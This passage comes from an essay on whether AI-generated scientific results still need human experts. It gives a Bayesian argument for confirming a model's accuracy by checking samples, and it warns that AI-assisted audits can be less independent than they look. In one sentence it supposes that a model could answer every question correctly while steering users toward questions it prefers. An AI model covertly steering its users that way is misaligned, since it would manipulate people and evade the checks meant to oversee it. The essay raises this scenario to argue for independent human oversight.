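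Drawing on Hogg, Karamanis writes in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* that giving the process to a machine would remove "the only part of it that anyone actually needed". This is a strong reason for Alice to do her own project, but not for putting an expert in charge of an agent, because Alice learns by doing the work the agent would otherwise do. The argument also applies much less to medicine, where Karamanis acknowledges that a cure for Alzheimer's would be invaluable whoever or whatever found it.

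### How would anyone know that the model was right?

Nobody can confirm a model's accuracy just by asking it. Suppose a field thinks it equally likely that a new model gets 0.1% of its results wrong or 5%. Evidence changes these odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model is good) / (chance of the evidence if it is bad)

If either model would output a claim that it is reliable, the claim is equally likely from both, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Suppose experts then check 100 randomly chosen results perfectly and find no errors. The chance of this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, for the good model and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for the bad one. The odds that the model is good rise to about 150 to 1.

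Those 100 checks could support confidence in many thousands of similar results, but less confidence in results from a new field, where the model might be less accurate. They would also reveal little about the model's aims, since it could answer every question correctly while steering its users towards the questions it preferred.

Heidari and Mohseni conclude that people need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the AI, and that this check requires humans who understand the work until people have another way to confirm the AI's accuracy and aims. This is a little too strong for individual results, since Lean can validate a proof that nobody understands and a trial can show that a drug works. But experts have to design such checks and decide what they cover.

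A check can also be less independent than it looks. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) discloses that generative AI assisted with the checking, and that its writers had contributed to the reviews they summarised. If the AI that assisted tends to miss the same errors as OpenAI's model, putting human names on the audit won't correct for that.

### An expert for every result?

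These reasons call for different people, and not all of them have to be experts:

| Reason | Who has to be involved |
|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the result | A person who signs each paper, and an expert only if signing includes being able to explain it |
| People should understand the science | Experts somewhere in the field, possibly after others have started using the result |
| People should direct research | The public and funders for priorities, researchers for methods |
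| Astrophysics is for the people who do it | Students and researchers who do the work themselves |
| A model can't confirm its own reliability | Experts who design checks and examine samples, more often in new fields |

Heidari and Mohseni come closest to requiring an expert for every result. They recommend that a named author take responsibility for each conclusion and be able to defend it without AI. But they would let fields adapt this default, and they would let people use verified findings that nobody can yet explain.

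Karamanis claims that stronger models will still need supervisors. Of these reasons for keeping experts, only the need for an independent check supports that claim, because the others don't concern possible mistakes. It supports a weaker version of the claim, in which experts test the model but don't need to review each piece of work. The other reasons could justify keeping experts even if the claim were false.
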